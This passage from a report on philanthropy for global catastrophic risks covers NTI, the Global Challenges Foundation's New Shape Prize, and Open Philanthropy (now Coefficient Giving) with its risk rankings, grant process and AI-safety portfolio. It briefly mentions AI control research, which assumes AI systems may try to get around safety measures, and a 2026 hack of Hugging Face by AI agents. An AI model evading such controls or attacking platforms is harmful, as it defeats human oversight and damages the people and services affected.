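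Buffett said he wanted to move the risk of nuclear terrorism "as close to zero as possible". Anyone who compares causes would object that the last bit of risk is usually the most expensive to remove, and would stop funding the work once a dollar did more good elsewhere. Asteroids are the extreme case, since Ord puts the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million, against one in ten for AI. On those figures AI is 100,000 times as likely to cause one, and an asteroid telescope would have to be remarkably good value to compete. But the asteroid estimate is based on craters and known orbits, whereas the AI estimate is a judgement. Ord's comparison also leaves out the smaller asteroids that the Sentinel telescope was mainly meant to find.

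The Gates Foundation doesn't fit the contrast neatly either. It has long chosen health programmes using estimates of cost per life saved, much as effective altruists often do. It differs more in whose lives it counts. Gates and Wellcome justified CEPI by the epidemics likely to occur within years, and most of CEPI's first targets could not have ended civilisation. A donor who gives great weight to future generations would spend more on preventing an engineered virus that could kill billions. Shulman and Thornley's argument suggests that a donor who cares only about living people might do the same if the chance of such a virus is high enough, so a difference in spending need not come from a difference in values.

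They have differed more sharply over how to work with governments. Effective-altruist funders pay for policy research and advocacy, while Buffett, Gates and Wellcome put money into institutions that governments help run and fund. Government funding can far exceed what any donor has. But governments can also slow a project down, as they did with the fuel bank, which took thirteen years, and a funder who expects the dangerous years to come soon may not be willing to wait.

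### Who is still paying

Gates and Wellcome are by far the largest of these funders. The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026 and to close by the end of 2045, and Wellcome has been spending roughly £1.6 billion a year. Only a small part of either budget goes to preventing global catastrophes, so even a minor change in their priorities could matter more to biosecurity than the loss of a specialist funder. Sloan and Skoll no longer run their programmes, and B612 remains a small charity.

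NTI has outlasted its original source of money. Turner died in 2026, and neither he nor Buffett appears on its published donor lists for 2024 and 2025. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) reports spending of $23.2 million in 2025, less than half the $50 million a year that Turner promised in 2001, before adjusting for inflation. Individuals supplied 47% of its income, foundations 31%, companies 19% and foreign governments 3%. NTI accepts no money from the American government.

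NTI's mix of funders can change quickly. In 2024 it spent $26.0 million and received 78% of its income from foundations, according to its *2024 Impact Report*. The Gates Foundation, MacArthur and Ploughshares were among its donors that year but aren't on the 2025 list. In an organisation this size, one large gift or multi-year grant could account for much of the change, so the figures don't show that foundations are abandoning NTI.

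The main supporters that NTI thanks for 2025 are the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, Coefficient Giving, the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, and Ray and Meredith Rothrock. Michael Peterson, who runs his family's foundation, and Ray Rothrock, a venture investor, also sit on NTI's board. Turner started NTI without help from effective altruists, but it now gets some of its money from Coefficient, the largest funder to come out of their movement. Biology is still NTI's biggest programme, but spending on it fell from $8.5 million in 2024 to $4.8 million in 2025.

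## The Global Challenges Foundation

In 2012 László Szombatfalvy, a Swedish investor, gave 500 million kronor (about $75 million), roughly half his fortune, to start the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. Like Ted Turner and Jeff Skoll, he became interested in global threats independently of effective altruism. He wanted above all to change how countries make decisions together, because he thought bad decision-making lay behind all the worst threats.

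### From the stock market to global governance

Szombatfalvy began a law degree in Budapest after the Second World War but switched to art, which was then the subject least likely to cause political trouble, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He became a professional illusionist and fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule. In the mid-1960s he started trading shares with 6,000 kronor. In 1971 he left a job in the finance department of Shell's Swedish company to trade full time, and he became well known for his method of calculating an investment's risk. He withdrew from the market in the late 1980s and later tried to apply the same kind of analysis to humanity's problems. His book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* came out in 2009.

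Szombatfalvy thought the biggest threats stemmed from the world's inability to deal with them. With climate change, for example, a country that burns coal gets all the electricity but suffers only part of the damage, so it gains by letting others cut back first. A country that keeps nuclear weapons also endangers people abroad, who have no say. A foundation that funds work on one threat at a time has to start again whenever a new one appears. But if the underlying fault is that no international body can overrule these governments, better institutions would reduce the dangers of climate change and nuclear weapons at once.

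This theory fits some threats better than others. NASA, for example, can build a telescope to look for asteroids without asking any other government. The remedy would also be hard to put into practice, because the governments whose rivalry causes the trouble would have to agree to it. The Nunn–Lugar programme needed votes in Congress and Russian cooperation, and the fuel bank needed the approval of an agency that already existed. A new system of global decision-making would need the consent of nearly every government, including those that gain most from the present one.

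The endowment of 500 million kronor was large for the field, at more than seven times what Elon Musk pledged to AI safety research in 2015. But at a return of 5% after inflation, it yields only 25 million kronor a year, or less than $4 million, to cover the foundation's staff and everyone they support.

### Reports, surveys and small grants

In its early years the foundation worked closely with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In February 2015 it published *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin, who managed the project for the foundation, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The list included climate change, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology and AI, and ended with bad global governance. Pamlin and Armstrong described two ways governance could fail. Governments might leave a solvable problem unsolved, as Szombatfalvy feared, or create something worse,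 such as a worldwide totalitarian state.

The foundation has published regular reports on global risks since then. The 2016 edition attracted press attention with its claim that an average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. The claim depended on a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which the economist Nicholas Stern had assumed in his 2006 review of climate change so that he could weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive today. He had not estimated the figure from evidence, so the comparison was much weaker than it sounded. Shulman and Thornley's similar comparison at least uses separate estimates for each threat, which readers can dispute one at a time.

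The foundation also surveyed public opinion in 2017. About eight in ten respondents considered climate change a catastrophic risk, and seven in ten Britons supported what one newspaper called a "world government" to protect humanity from catastrophes. The British result is poor evidence that voters would back any particular reform, because people can support the general idea in a survey without accepting that foreigners might outvote them on taxes or troops.

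Some of its research grants were very small. *Five GCR grants from the Global Challenges Foundation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five grants of €10,000 each for overviews of research on catastrophic risks or global governance. Together they came to about a tenth of what the foundation gave each winner of the New Shape Prize, its best-known project.

### The New Shape Prize

In November 2016 the foundation offered $5 million in prizes for new models of global governance, with at least $1 million for the best entry. It also promised to help put the winning ideas into practice. It received more than 2,700 entries from 122 countries and describes the competition as the largest ever in the social sciences.

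The foundation narrowed these to about 60 semi-finalists and then 14 finalists, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament and whose director was a semi-finalist. In May 2018 more than 200 people met in Stockholm to discuss the 14 proposals in small groups. A jury then chose three winners, who received $600,000 each.

The awards totaled $1.8 million, or 36% of the announced $5 million, and nobody received the promised $1 million. The foundation later supported five working groups that grew out of the Stockholm meeting, so some of the remaining $3.2 million may have gone to them. But people had decided whether to enter based on the announced $5 million.

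Prizes work best when judges can test the result. A sponsor who offers a prize for flying across the Atlantic pays only if a pilot succeeds. Nobody can test a new United Nations before adopting it, so the jury had to reward the proposals it found most convincing, much as a grant committee would have done. A competition also depends on a lot of unpaid work. If each of the 2,700 entries took only a week, the entrants together spent more than fifty years on them, and almost all of them earned nothing. But a small foundation could hardly have found that many people and groups with ideas about global governance by asking experts whom to fund.

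The shortlist in the Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* includes a global municipal congress, insurance-based governance, a blockchain scheme and a plan to "model global evolution from its quantum genome". Only one title mentions existential risks, and it proposes a world agency to deal with them and with advanced technologies. Judging by the titles alone, the prize seems to have attracted mostly people who wanted to reform the world's institutions for reasons other than existential risk.

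### What became of the winning proposals

Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff wrote the most ambitious of the three winning proposals. They wanted to revise the UN Charter so that voters would elect the General Assembly directly. They also proposed a second chamber for civil society and a standing UN army. They expanded the proposal into a book, which Cambridge University Press published, and founded the Global Governance Forum to promote it.

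Amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, who would probably lose power under the plan. The foundation now works with a coalition named after Article 109 of the Charter, which allows members to call a conference to review the whole document. No permanent member can veto the conference, but any of them can block the changes it recommends.

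Other critics worry about what would happen if such a plan succeeded. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008, in a book on global catastrophic risks that Nick Bostrom co-edited, that a world government would make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. A dictatorship today has foreign rivals, and its subjects can see that people in freer countries live better, but a world dictatorship would face neither problem. This is the second kind of bad governance that Pamlin and Armstrong warned about in the foundation's own report. An elected assembly would give some protection, although elected governments have turned into dictatorships before.

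Natalie Samarasinghe's more modest proposal was to open the UN's existing decision-making bodies to businesses, non-governmental organisations and young people's representatives. She was then executive director of the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK), according to its *UNA congratulates Executive Director on winning the 'New Shape' Prize*. People who met at the Stockholm forum started Together First, a campaign for global reform that UNA-UK coordinated with the foundation's support. UNA-UK says the campaign grew into a coalition of more than 150 organisations.

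The third winner, Soushiant Zanganehpour, proposed using AI and other technologies to let ordinary people take part in global decisions. He later developed Swae, software that helps an organisation's members propose and debate ideas.

The prize helped to produce a book, a campaign, a new institute and a software company. It has not produced a new system of global governance, and the General Assembly is still made up of government delegates. Daryl Kimball's objection to MacArthur's deadline applies here too, since nobody could reasonably expect a new UN within eight years. But a foundation whose goal takes longer than that has almost no way of finding out whether its strategy is wrong.

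### After Szombatfalvy

Szombatfalvy died in August 2022, and his foundation continued without needing another donor. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* lists seven board members, who now control his money. Five of them come from finance or business journalism, and four have worked for the same Swedish business magazine. None specializes in catastrophic risk, although Anna Lindstedt, a diplomat, helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement. The climate scientist Johan Rockström, who had been involved since the beginning, left the board in February 2025 to become an adviser.

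The foundation has seven staff. Anja Olin Pape, previously its head of programmes, became executive director on 1 July 2026 after six years there. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026) quotes her promise to lead it in Szombatfalvy's spirit, so it seems unlikely to change its theory.

Its methods have changed more. It now works mainly through organisations it has chosen. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Initiatives* lists 28 of them but gives no amounts. They include the office of the UN secretary-general, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative and the Earth Commission, a group of scientists who study how much environmental damage the planet can absorb. At least four have links to the prize. The Global Governance Forum came out of a winning entry, the director of Democracy Without Borders was a semi-finalist, and the Stimson Center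 and the Igarapé Institute helped to launch Together First. Samarasinghe is now one of the foundation's advisers. The competition seems to have served partly to introduce the foundation to future partners, though at a high cost.

Security has become a larger part of the foundation's work. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) describes two years of work to strengthen its programme on "common security", which is based on the idea that military strength alone cannot make countries safe. The programme supports work on international law, peaceful settlement of disputes, and the security risks of climate change and military AI. In February 2026 the foundation joined the consortium of nuclear funders that Carnegie runs, even though two of the other members, Founders Pledge and Longview, make grants on quite different reasoning. The foundation's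 announcement gave no amount.

### Independence and its limits

Because the foundation had its own endowment, it could back ideas that few other donors would support. Nobody could withdraw their money because they thought a world parliament was hopeless, and the board didn't have to agree with Open Philanthropy about which risks were most urgent. But the foundation also had no other major donor to ask why the prize had paid out so little, or what the foundation had achieved after a decade.

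Its reports don't provide much of an outside check either. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters by leading scientists and officials, but several of these contributors have ties to the foundation. Rockström and David Obura, who chairs the main intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, advise the foundation. Rockström and his co-author Fatima Denton lead the Earth Commission, a partner of the foundation. Wilfred Wan, who wrote about weapons of mass destruction, works at another partner, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They are well qualified, but the foundation would be more likely to hear that its theory is wrong if it also asked people who doubt that theory.

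Researchers on existential risk seem to have made little use of the foundation's work since its early collaboration with FHI. The Effective Altruism Forum post says that its writer seldom heard about the foundation and recognised only two of the people who had written the five research overviews, both from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. That is one person's impression, but none of the foundation's 28 current partners is an institute that studies existential risk as a whole.

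One reason may be that the two sides now worry about different things. The 2015 list had twelve risks, while the 2026 report covers five: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. It has no separate chapter on pandemics or on AI that people cannot control. It does have one on asteroids, although Toby Ord estimates that they pose a far smaller existential risk than AI.

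This choice makes more sense on Szombatfalvy's theory than on probability alone, because asteroids are one of the few dangers on which countries already cooperate reasonably well. Governments share warnings and plan possible deflection missions through two international groups that the UN endorsed. A foundation that wants governments to manage other dangers together has good reason to study how this cooperation works, even if the danger from asteroids is tiny.

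## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Unlike László Szombatfalvy, who settled on a cause before he set up his foundation, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz spent several years comparing causes before they gave away much of their fortune. Tuna quit her job as a journalist in 2010 to work on this. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), people often advised her to follow her passions, but she wanted to know where the money would help others most.

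### From GiveWell Labs to an independent funder

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007. It recommended charities that had strong evidence of helping people cheaply, mostly in poor countries. That standard ruled out most research and policy work, because a trial can't test, for example, whether a policy prevented a war. GiveWell therefore opened GiveWell Labs in 2011, where staff could consider any kind of gift in any field. Tuna and Moskovitz had just set up Good Ventures, which announced a partnership with GiveWell in June 2012.

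The partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. Good Ventures' *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* (2014) explains that this was at first only a brand, and that the people working on it worked for one partner or the other. It became a separate company in June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, gave several reasons for the split. Riskier grants might have damaged GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and uncontroversial. Some grantees had also misunderstood what Open Philanthropy was looking for because they associated it with GiveWell. As a company, it could also consider supporting political candidates.

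Open Philanthropy (2017) described 2016 as its first year of large-scale giving, with over $100 million in grants, not counting the couple's gifts to GiveWell's top charities. The staff had spent most of the previous four years deciding what to fund.

### Ranking the risks

In 2014 the staff set out to choose a few catastrophic risks that they could fund work on for years. They judged each risk on three criteria. Importance meant how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would do. Crowdedness, which effective altruists now usually describe by its opposite, neglectedness, meant how much money and attention the risk already received. Tractability meant how much a new donor could achieve. Alexander Berger, then on GiveWell's staff and now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, published the tentative results in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014).

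Berger thought natural disasters were less worrying than man-made ones. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 10% every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 4% (0.9 to the power of 30), so the natural risk is probably much lower than 10%. Berger acknowledged that this argument is weakened because only the descendants of survivors are around to do the calculation.

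The evidence on particular hazards supported the same conclusion. An asteroid big enough to cause a possible global catastrophe hits about once in 700,000 years, or a 1 in 7,000 chance per century. But NASA had already found 93% of these asteroids, and none of those was going to hit the Earth in the next few centuries. That left about a 1 in 100,000 chance of an impact in the next century. Engineered viruses and advanced AI are too new for history to provide similar reassurance about them.

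Open Philanthropy (2015) updated the ranking early the next year. This table combines the two posts.

| Risk | Assessment in 2014 | Place in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biological weapons | A credible threat already, and new biotechnology could make it worse; about $5 billion a year from the US government but very little from foundations | Top priority |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Perhaps cheap enough for one small country to try alone; about $10 million a year for research worldwide | Second tier |
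| Advanced AI | Possibly extreme harm, but most AI researchers saw little danger | Second tier |
| Geomagnetic storms | Sources disagreed on whether a severe solar storm could black out a region for weeks or much of the world for years | Second tier, pending more research |
| Nuclear war | Extreme harm, but foundations already gave tens of millions of dollars a year | Below the top two tiers |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Less than a 1% chance per century of one that ruins harvests; nobody can prevent it | Below the top two tiers |
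| Asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 per century; NASA was already looking | Below the top two tiers |

Biosecurity came first partly because better preparation for natural pandemics helps people now and might help against an engineered one later. Private money could also influence how the government spent its $5 billion. The staff thought the subject so complicated that they needed a full-time specialist, and they made hiring one their highest priority.

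Berger and Karnofsky disagreed about AI. Berger was inclined to trust the majority of AI researchers, who weren't worried, and guessed that AI would get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering. Karnofsky had told Jaan Tallinn three years earlier that useful safety research was hardly possible so far ahead, but he now thought the stakes justified trying even if the chance of success was low. Many well-qualified researchers signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference, which weakened Berger's main objection. But after Elon Musk pledged $10 million, the staff were unsure how much was left for them to fund.

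An open letter could change the ranking so quickly because the ranking rested largely on judgement. The staff had tried to check their judgement by talking to people who compared catastrophic risks for a living, but Berger noted that most of those people had ties to effective altruism, as GiveWell did. He also said he had low confidence in the result.

### Why nuclear security missed out

Berger thought nuclear war already got more funding than his leading candidates, though he did not think it was less dangerous. Foundations were spending about $30 million a year on it, while he knew of no other catastrophic risk except climate change that got more than single-digit millions. GiveWell also doubted that more money would speed up disarmament. American and Russian arsenals had been shrinking for decades and might keep shrinking anyway, and experts saw few openings for a new donor. The biggest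 gap, policy work outside the United States, would be hard for an American funder to fill.

The crowdedness argument depended on a handful of foundations staying. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* lists what the five largest gave in 2012:

| Funder | Nuclear security funding, 2012 |
|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $8.5 million |
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | $6.5 million |
| Ploughshares Fund | $5 million |
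| Hewlett Foundation | $4 million |
| Sloan Foundation | $3 million |

Hewlett had left the field by 2015, and MacArthur ended its programme in 2023. Together they had supplied almost half of the $27 million in this table. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI and biosecurity. It did not replace the lost funding, according to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

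Nuclear work would now be favoured over AI safety on crowdedness alone. In 2025 Open Philanthropy and its successor committed $351 million to AI safety, roughly twelve times the estimated total of about $30 million a year in private nuclear funding after MacArthur left. A funder who prefers AI must therefore believe that it is much more dangerous than nuclear war, or that money does much more to reduce the danger. Many people at Coefficient believe both, but Berger gave a different reason in 2014.

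### Funding the study of nuclear winter

Open Philanthropy paid for research on one neglected question about nuclear war, how many people would starve afterward. Some scientists had estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan could put up to a billion people at risk of starvation. GiveWell's staff thought this was too high, because China held large grain reserves, farmers could slaughter livestock and leave the feed for people, and high prices would encourage everyone to grow more food. They suspected that the crop models left out how people would adapt.

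In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,982,206 over three years for Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado Boulder, two leading researchers on the climate effects of nuclear war. According to Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling* (2017), they would first work out which wars were plausible and how much would burn in each. They would then estimate how much soot would rise, how it would spread through the atmosphere, and how far it would cool the climate. Finally, they would study the effects on crops, the oceans, the world economy and food supplies. Most of the money was for graduate students and young researchers. Good Ventures' *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)* records another $3 million over three years.

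In 2022, during the second grant's term, Lili Xia, Robock and their colleagues published estimates that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures were much higher than the estimate GiveWell's staff had doubted. *Extinction of the human species*, a journal article, contrasts them with the work of Reisner and colleagues, who predict that less soot would form and spread. Because the famine estimates depend on the soot estimates, they are too high if Reisner's team is right, however good the crop models are.

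Both grants went to Robock's team, which expects the worse outcome. The grants led to more detailed estimates, but a funder that wanted to settle the disagreement could also have paid Robock's critics, or paid both teams to test how cities burn. Still, the grants averaged about $1 million a year, a large sum for a subject that few other donors supported.

### How a grant gets made

Senior staff at Open Philanthropy put most of their effort into choosing fields and hiring programme officers, who each specialise in one field and look for projects in it. They then tried to leave the officers alone, following what Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, calls the 50/40/10 rule. If an officer recommends $20 million of grants in a year, senior staff must understand and agree with the case for at least $10 million of it. For up to $8 million more, they need only be able to imagine agreeing if they knew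 the field better. The officer can spend the last $2 million on grants that meet neither test, after some basic checks.

The rule protects unusual ideas from a committee that doesn't know the subject. It also lets one person decide, according to their own taste, which projects in a field get money, which is a bigger problem where applicants have no other large funder to try.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a typical grant now moves through the organisation:

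1. An officer finds a possible recipient, has a first conversation and asks senior colleagues whether they are interested. Some teams skip this step.
2. The officer investigates, usually for one to three months. This takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time.
3. The officer's manager and senior leaders read a longer write-up and decide, often within two weeks.
4. An outside payer runs its legal checks and sends the money. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for an American non-profit and 76 for a foreign university.
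5. The officer checks on progress, commonly every six months, and considers a renewal when the grant is about to end.

Tuna and Moskovitz don't have to judge each grant, but they decide how fast to spend their money. Good Ventures can also refuse to fund whole areas of work, and in 2024 it withdrew from several.

Grant approval became much faster in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) by Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, staff approved $10 million for his institute, which aims to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Faster approval can save a project months of waiting, but colleagues have fewer chances to spot a mistake.

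Outsiders also have less information about Open Philanthropy's grants than they once did. In its early years, it wrote in detail about why it made each grant and what might go wrong. By March 2017 it no longer did this for every grant, and now it usually publishes only basic information.

### Hits and worldviews

Unlike GiveWell, whose charities are supposed to work nearly every time, Open Philanthropy adopted "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. For example, a $1 million grant with a 5% chance of preventing $100 million of harm would probably achieve nothing, but its expected benefit is $5 million, so a hits-based funder would make it. Open Philanthropy said it was even open to projects that were more than 90% likely to fail.

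Berger's favourite example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It began as a side project by Stanford students, who received $250,000 in 2019 and had five fellows in their first group. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says MATS now runs several groups a year, each of around 100 people, and that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. That figure comes from MATS itself. MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so some of those admitted would surely have found jobs in the field anyway. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

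A funder who practices hits-based giving learns very little from failed grants. Good and bad grant officers will both make many grants that come to nothing, and a hit may take ten years to appear. A list of successes doesn't distinguish them either, since anyone who makes thousands of grants will have some. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) includes a partial remedy, which is to make predictions about each grant beforehand. Staff can then check whether projects they gave a 30% chance of success do succeed about 30% of the time.

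Coefficient also can't use expected value to decide how to divide its money among catastrophic risks, global health and farm animals. A donor who values future generations as much as the present one might prefer a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to any number of malaria nets. Another might care only about people alive now, and a third might think the suffering of billions of chickens outweighs both. The best use of the next dollar depends on which of these donors is right, which evidence can't settle.

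Coefficient divides its money among several moral outlooks, a practice it calls worldview diversification. This keeps the whole budget from being spent on the strength of one speculative argument. Within each share, staff try to move money until the last dollar does equal good in every area. But someone still has to choose the shares, and cost-effectiveness estimates don't help with that. Berger writes that some budget decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum.

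Coefficient's funding for both GiveWell's recommendations and AI safety is now growing fast. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts the 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety that year.

### The catastrophic-risk portfolio

Most of the figures below are commitments, and the cross-cutting row comes from the public grants database by way of Manifund.

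| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Landmark grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | OpenAI, $30 million (2017); Resolution, $160 million (2026) |
| Technical AI safety (part of the row above) | $46 million | $157 million | No separate figure | Redwood Research, over $70 million (2026) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, $16 million (2017) |
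| Cross-cutting work | No comparable figure | $85.0 million | $46.3 million by November | Nuclear winter research, $3 million (2017) and $3 million (2020) |

Adding up the rows could count some grants twice. The $351 million for AI is more than the $324.3 million in the database for Coefficient's whole AI fund, so it may include some field-building grants that also appear under cross-cutting work. Manifund puts the 2026 allocation to all catastrophic risks at $1 billion, but AI and biosecurity together now seem likely to exceed $1.15 billion.

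Totals for earlier years are less reliable. In November 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the organisation's AI safety grants to date at more than $580 million. Commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million, which would leave only about $61 million for the nine years before, and the grant to OpenAI was half of that. The $580 million figure therefore probably comes from a narrower or older count.

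#### AI

OpenAI was a little-known non-profit laboratory when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. It is now one of the leading AI companies, but a large effect isn't enough to make a grant a hit, and people who fear OpenAI's products can reasonably wonder whether this one made the world safer.

The benefits of Redwood Research are easier to see. Redwood works on "AI control", safety measures meant to hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. The UK government's AI Security Institute has taken up the same line of research. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the attack, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025, about half as much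 as the 2026 grant in the table.

The organisation made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, whose leader, Geoffrey Irving, is expanding its alignment research. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than twice the support it received over the previous four.

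#### Biosecurity

The first biosecurity grants funded policy work, including a panel of experts who studied how to strengthen America's biological defences. The Johns Hopkins centre received its $16 million several years after the Sloan Foundation, which had helped to build it, left the field. Andrew Snyder-Beattie joined in 2019 and now runs the programme.

He has organised it around four kinds of protection. The first is equipment such as elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. The second is making buildings and infrastructure safer, for example by cleaning indoor air. The third is detecting germs without knowing in advance which ones to look for, and the fourth is producing drugs and vaccines quickly. Masks and clean air can protect people from a virus nobody has seen before, and they would work on the first day of an outbreak, before any vaccine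 exists. CEPI, by contrast, started with vaccines for known diseases.

The programme has also worked on mirror bacteria, which scientists could one day build from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. The subject suits private funding because the threat doesn't exist yet, so no disease agency has patients to treat or an existing budget for it.

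Biosecurity ranked above AI in 2015, but AI received more than five times as much funding in 2025. The two fields increasingly overlap. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, who estimated that the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. AI models reached some of those abilities within months. The funder has supported LAB-Bench, a set of tests that developers use to check models for such abilities before release. The survey also supports the case for more masks and better detection, which help whether or not a virus's designer used AI.

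#### Cross-cutting work

In February 2014, GiveWell (2014) found only a few small groups working on catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. Coefficient Giving alone gave $85 million to cross-cutting work in 2025. It says its fund for this work focuses primarily on AI and biotechnology, despite the fund's broad name. Geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, in the second tier with AI in 2015, have no dedicated fund.

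### Late on technical safety

Open Philanthropy has admitted that it moved too slowly on technical AI safety, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as intended. As models improved, researchers could run useful experiments on them instead of theorising about future ones. The staff came to believe that this made grants more valuable, but were slow to act on it. In October 2025 they wrote that they were still catching up. They were glad that another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making independent grants in the meantime. That fund started in 2023 and has about one full-time employee.

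In early 2025 the team moved to correct the delay by inviting proposals on a detailed list of research topics and simplifying its approvals. It made more than 200 technical grants that year, worth $157 million, over three times the 2024 total. Nobody can say how much harm the delay did, because fewer researchers were ready to use the money in 2024.

Berger has acknowledged that he initially doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, which it didn't. In March 2026 he warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

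Staff time now limits Coefficient's grants more than money does. It had 43 people on AI-focused grant teams in autumn 2026, so $1 billion works out at about $23 million per person. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, says that hiring one fewer person usually leaves millions of dollars unused. Coefficient also lost Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, three of its most experienced thinkers on AI strategy, in 2025. Berger says he may rebuild a research team to help turn big ideas into grants.

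### A new name and more donors

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and began offering free advice to anyone with a large amount to give away. It had advised other donors for two years by then, and they had given more than $300 million on its recommendation. Berger reports that giving by these donors more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, out of more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed. The team that works with them grew from two people to ten.

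Up to a fifth of the money therefore came from outside Good Ventures. But most of the $300 million went to global health, so catastrophic-risk work probably depended on Tuna and Moskovitz for a larger share of its funding. By October 2025, the staff were also advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety.

Those donors may achieve more per dollar than Good Ventures does. Coefficient says it can usually offer them AI projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends. Part of the reason is that Good Ventures turns down some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, which leaves the best of them for other donors to fund. Many grantees also want less than half their budget to come from one source, so each dollar they get from someone else allows them to accept about one more from Good Ventures.

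Coefficient uses pooled funds in global health. For example, Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor are jointly funding a $165 million programme on health aid (Coefficient Giving, 2026). In AI policy, Coefficient usually advises donors separately, because lawmakers care who is paying. A conservative group benefits more from a recognisably conservative donor, and a European group from a European donor. Outside donors can also overrule Coefficient's advice, which gives a rejected project another chance at funding. But if they all follow the same advisers, the field will have more sources of money without many more opinions about how to spend it.

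More donors and bigger grants bring new conflicts of interest. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and it funds groups that try to influence how governments regulate them. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in those companies and the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The policy removes the most direct conflict, but Coefficient would still benefit indirectly if the shares rose and it could spend less of its own money on nets. The policy doesn't cover Moskovitz and Tuna's separate stake in the AI company Anthropic.

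## The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to the first existential-risk institutes, has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. SFF has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants, according to Manifund. Tallinn relies on a company with a staff of ten and on outsiders who choose grants part time, whereas Coefficient Giving employs more than 200 people.

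Before that, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, made grants with his donations. Andrew Critch, who had been central to that work, oversaw the move to new organisations. He now sits on the two-person board of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps run the fund's programmes and builds its software.

### Tallinn's fortune and his pledge

After Skype, Tallinn invested in start-ups, including AI companies. Fortune (2020) reported on gifts he had made in cryptocurrency. An early investment in Anthropic has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

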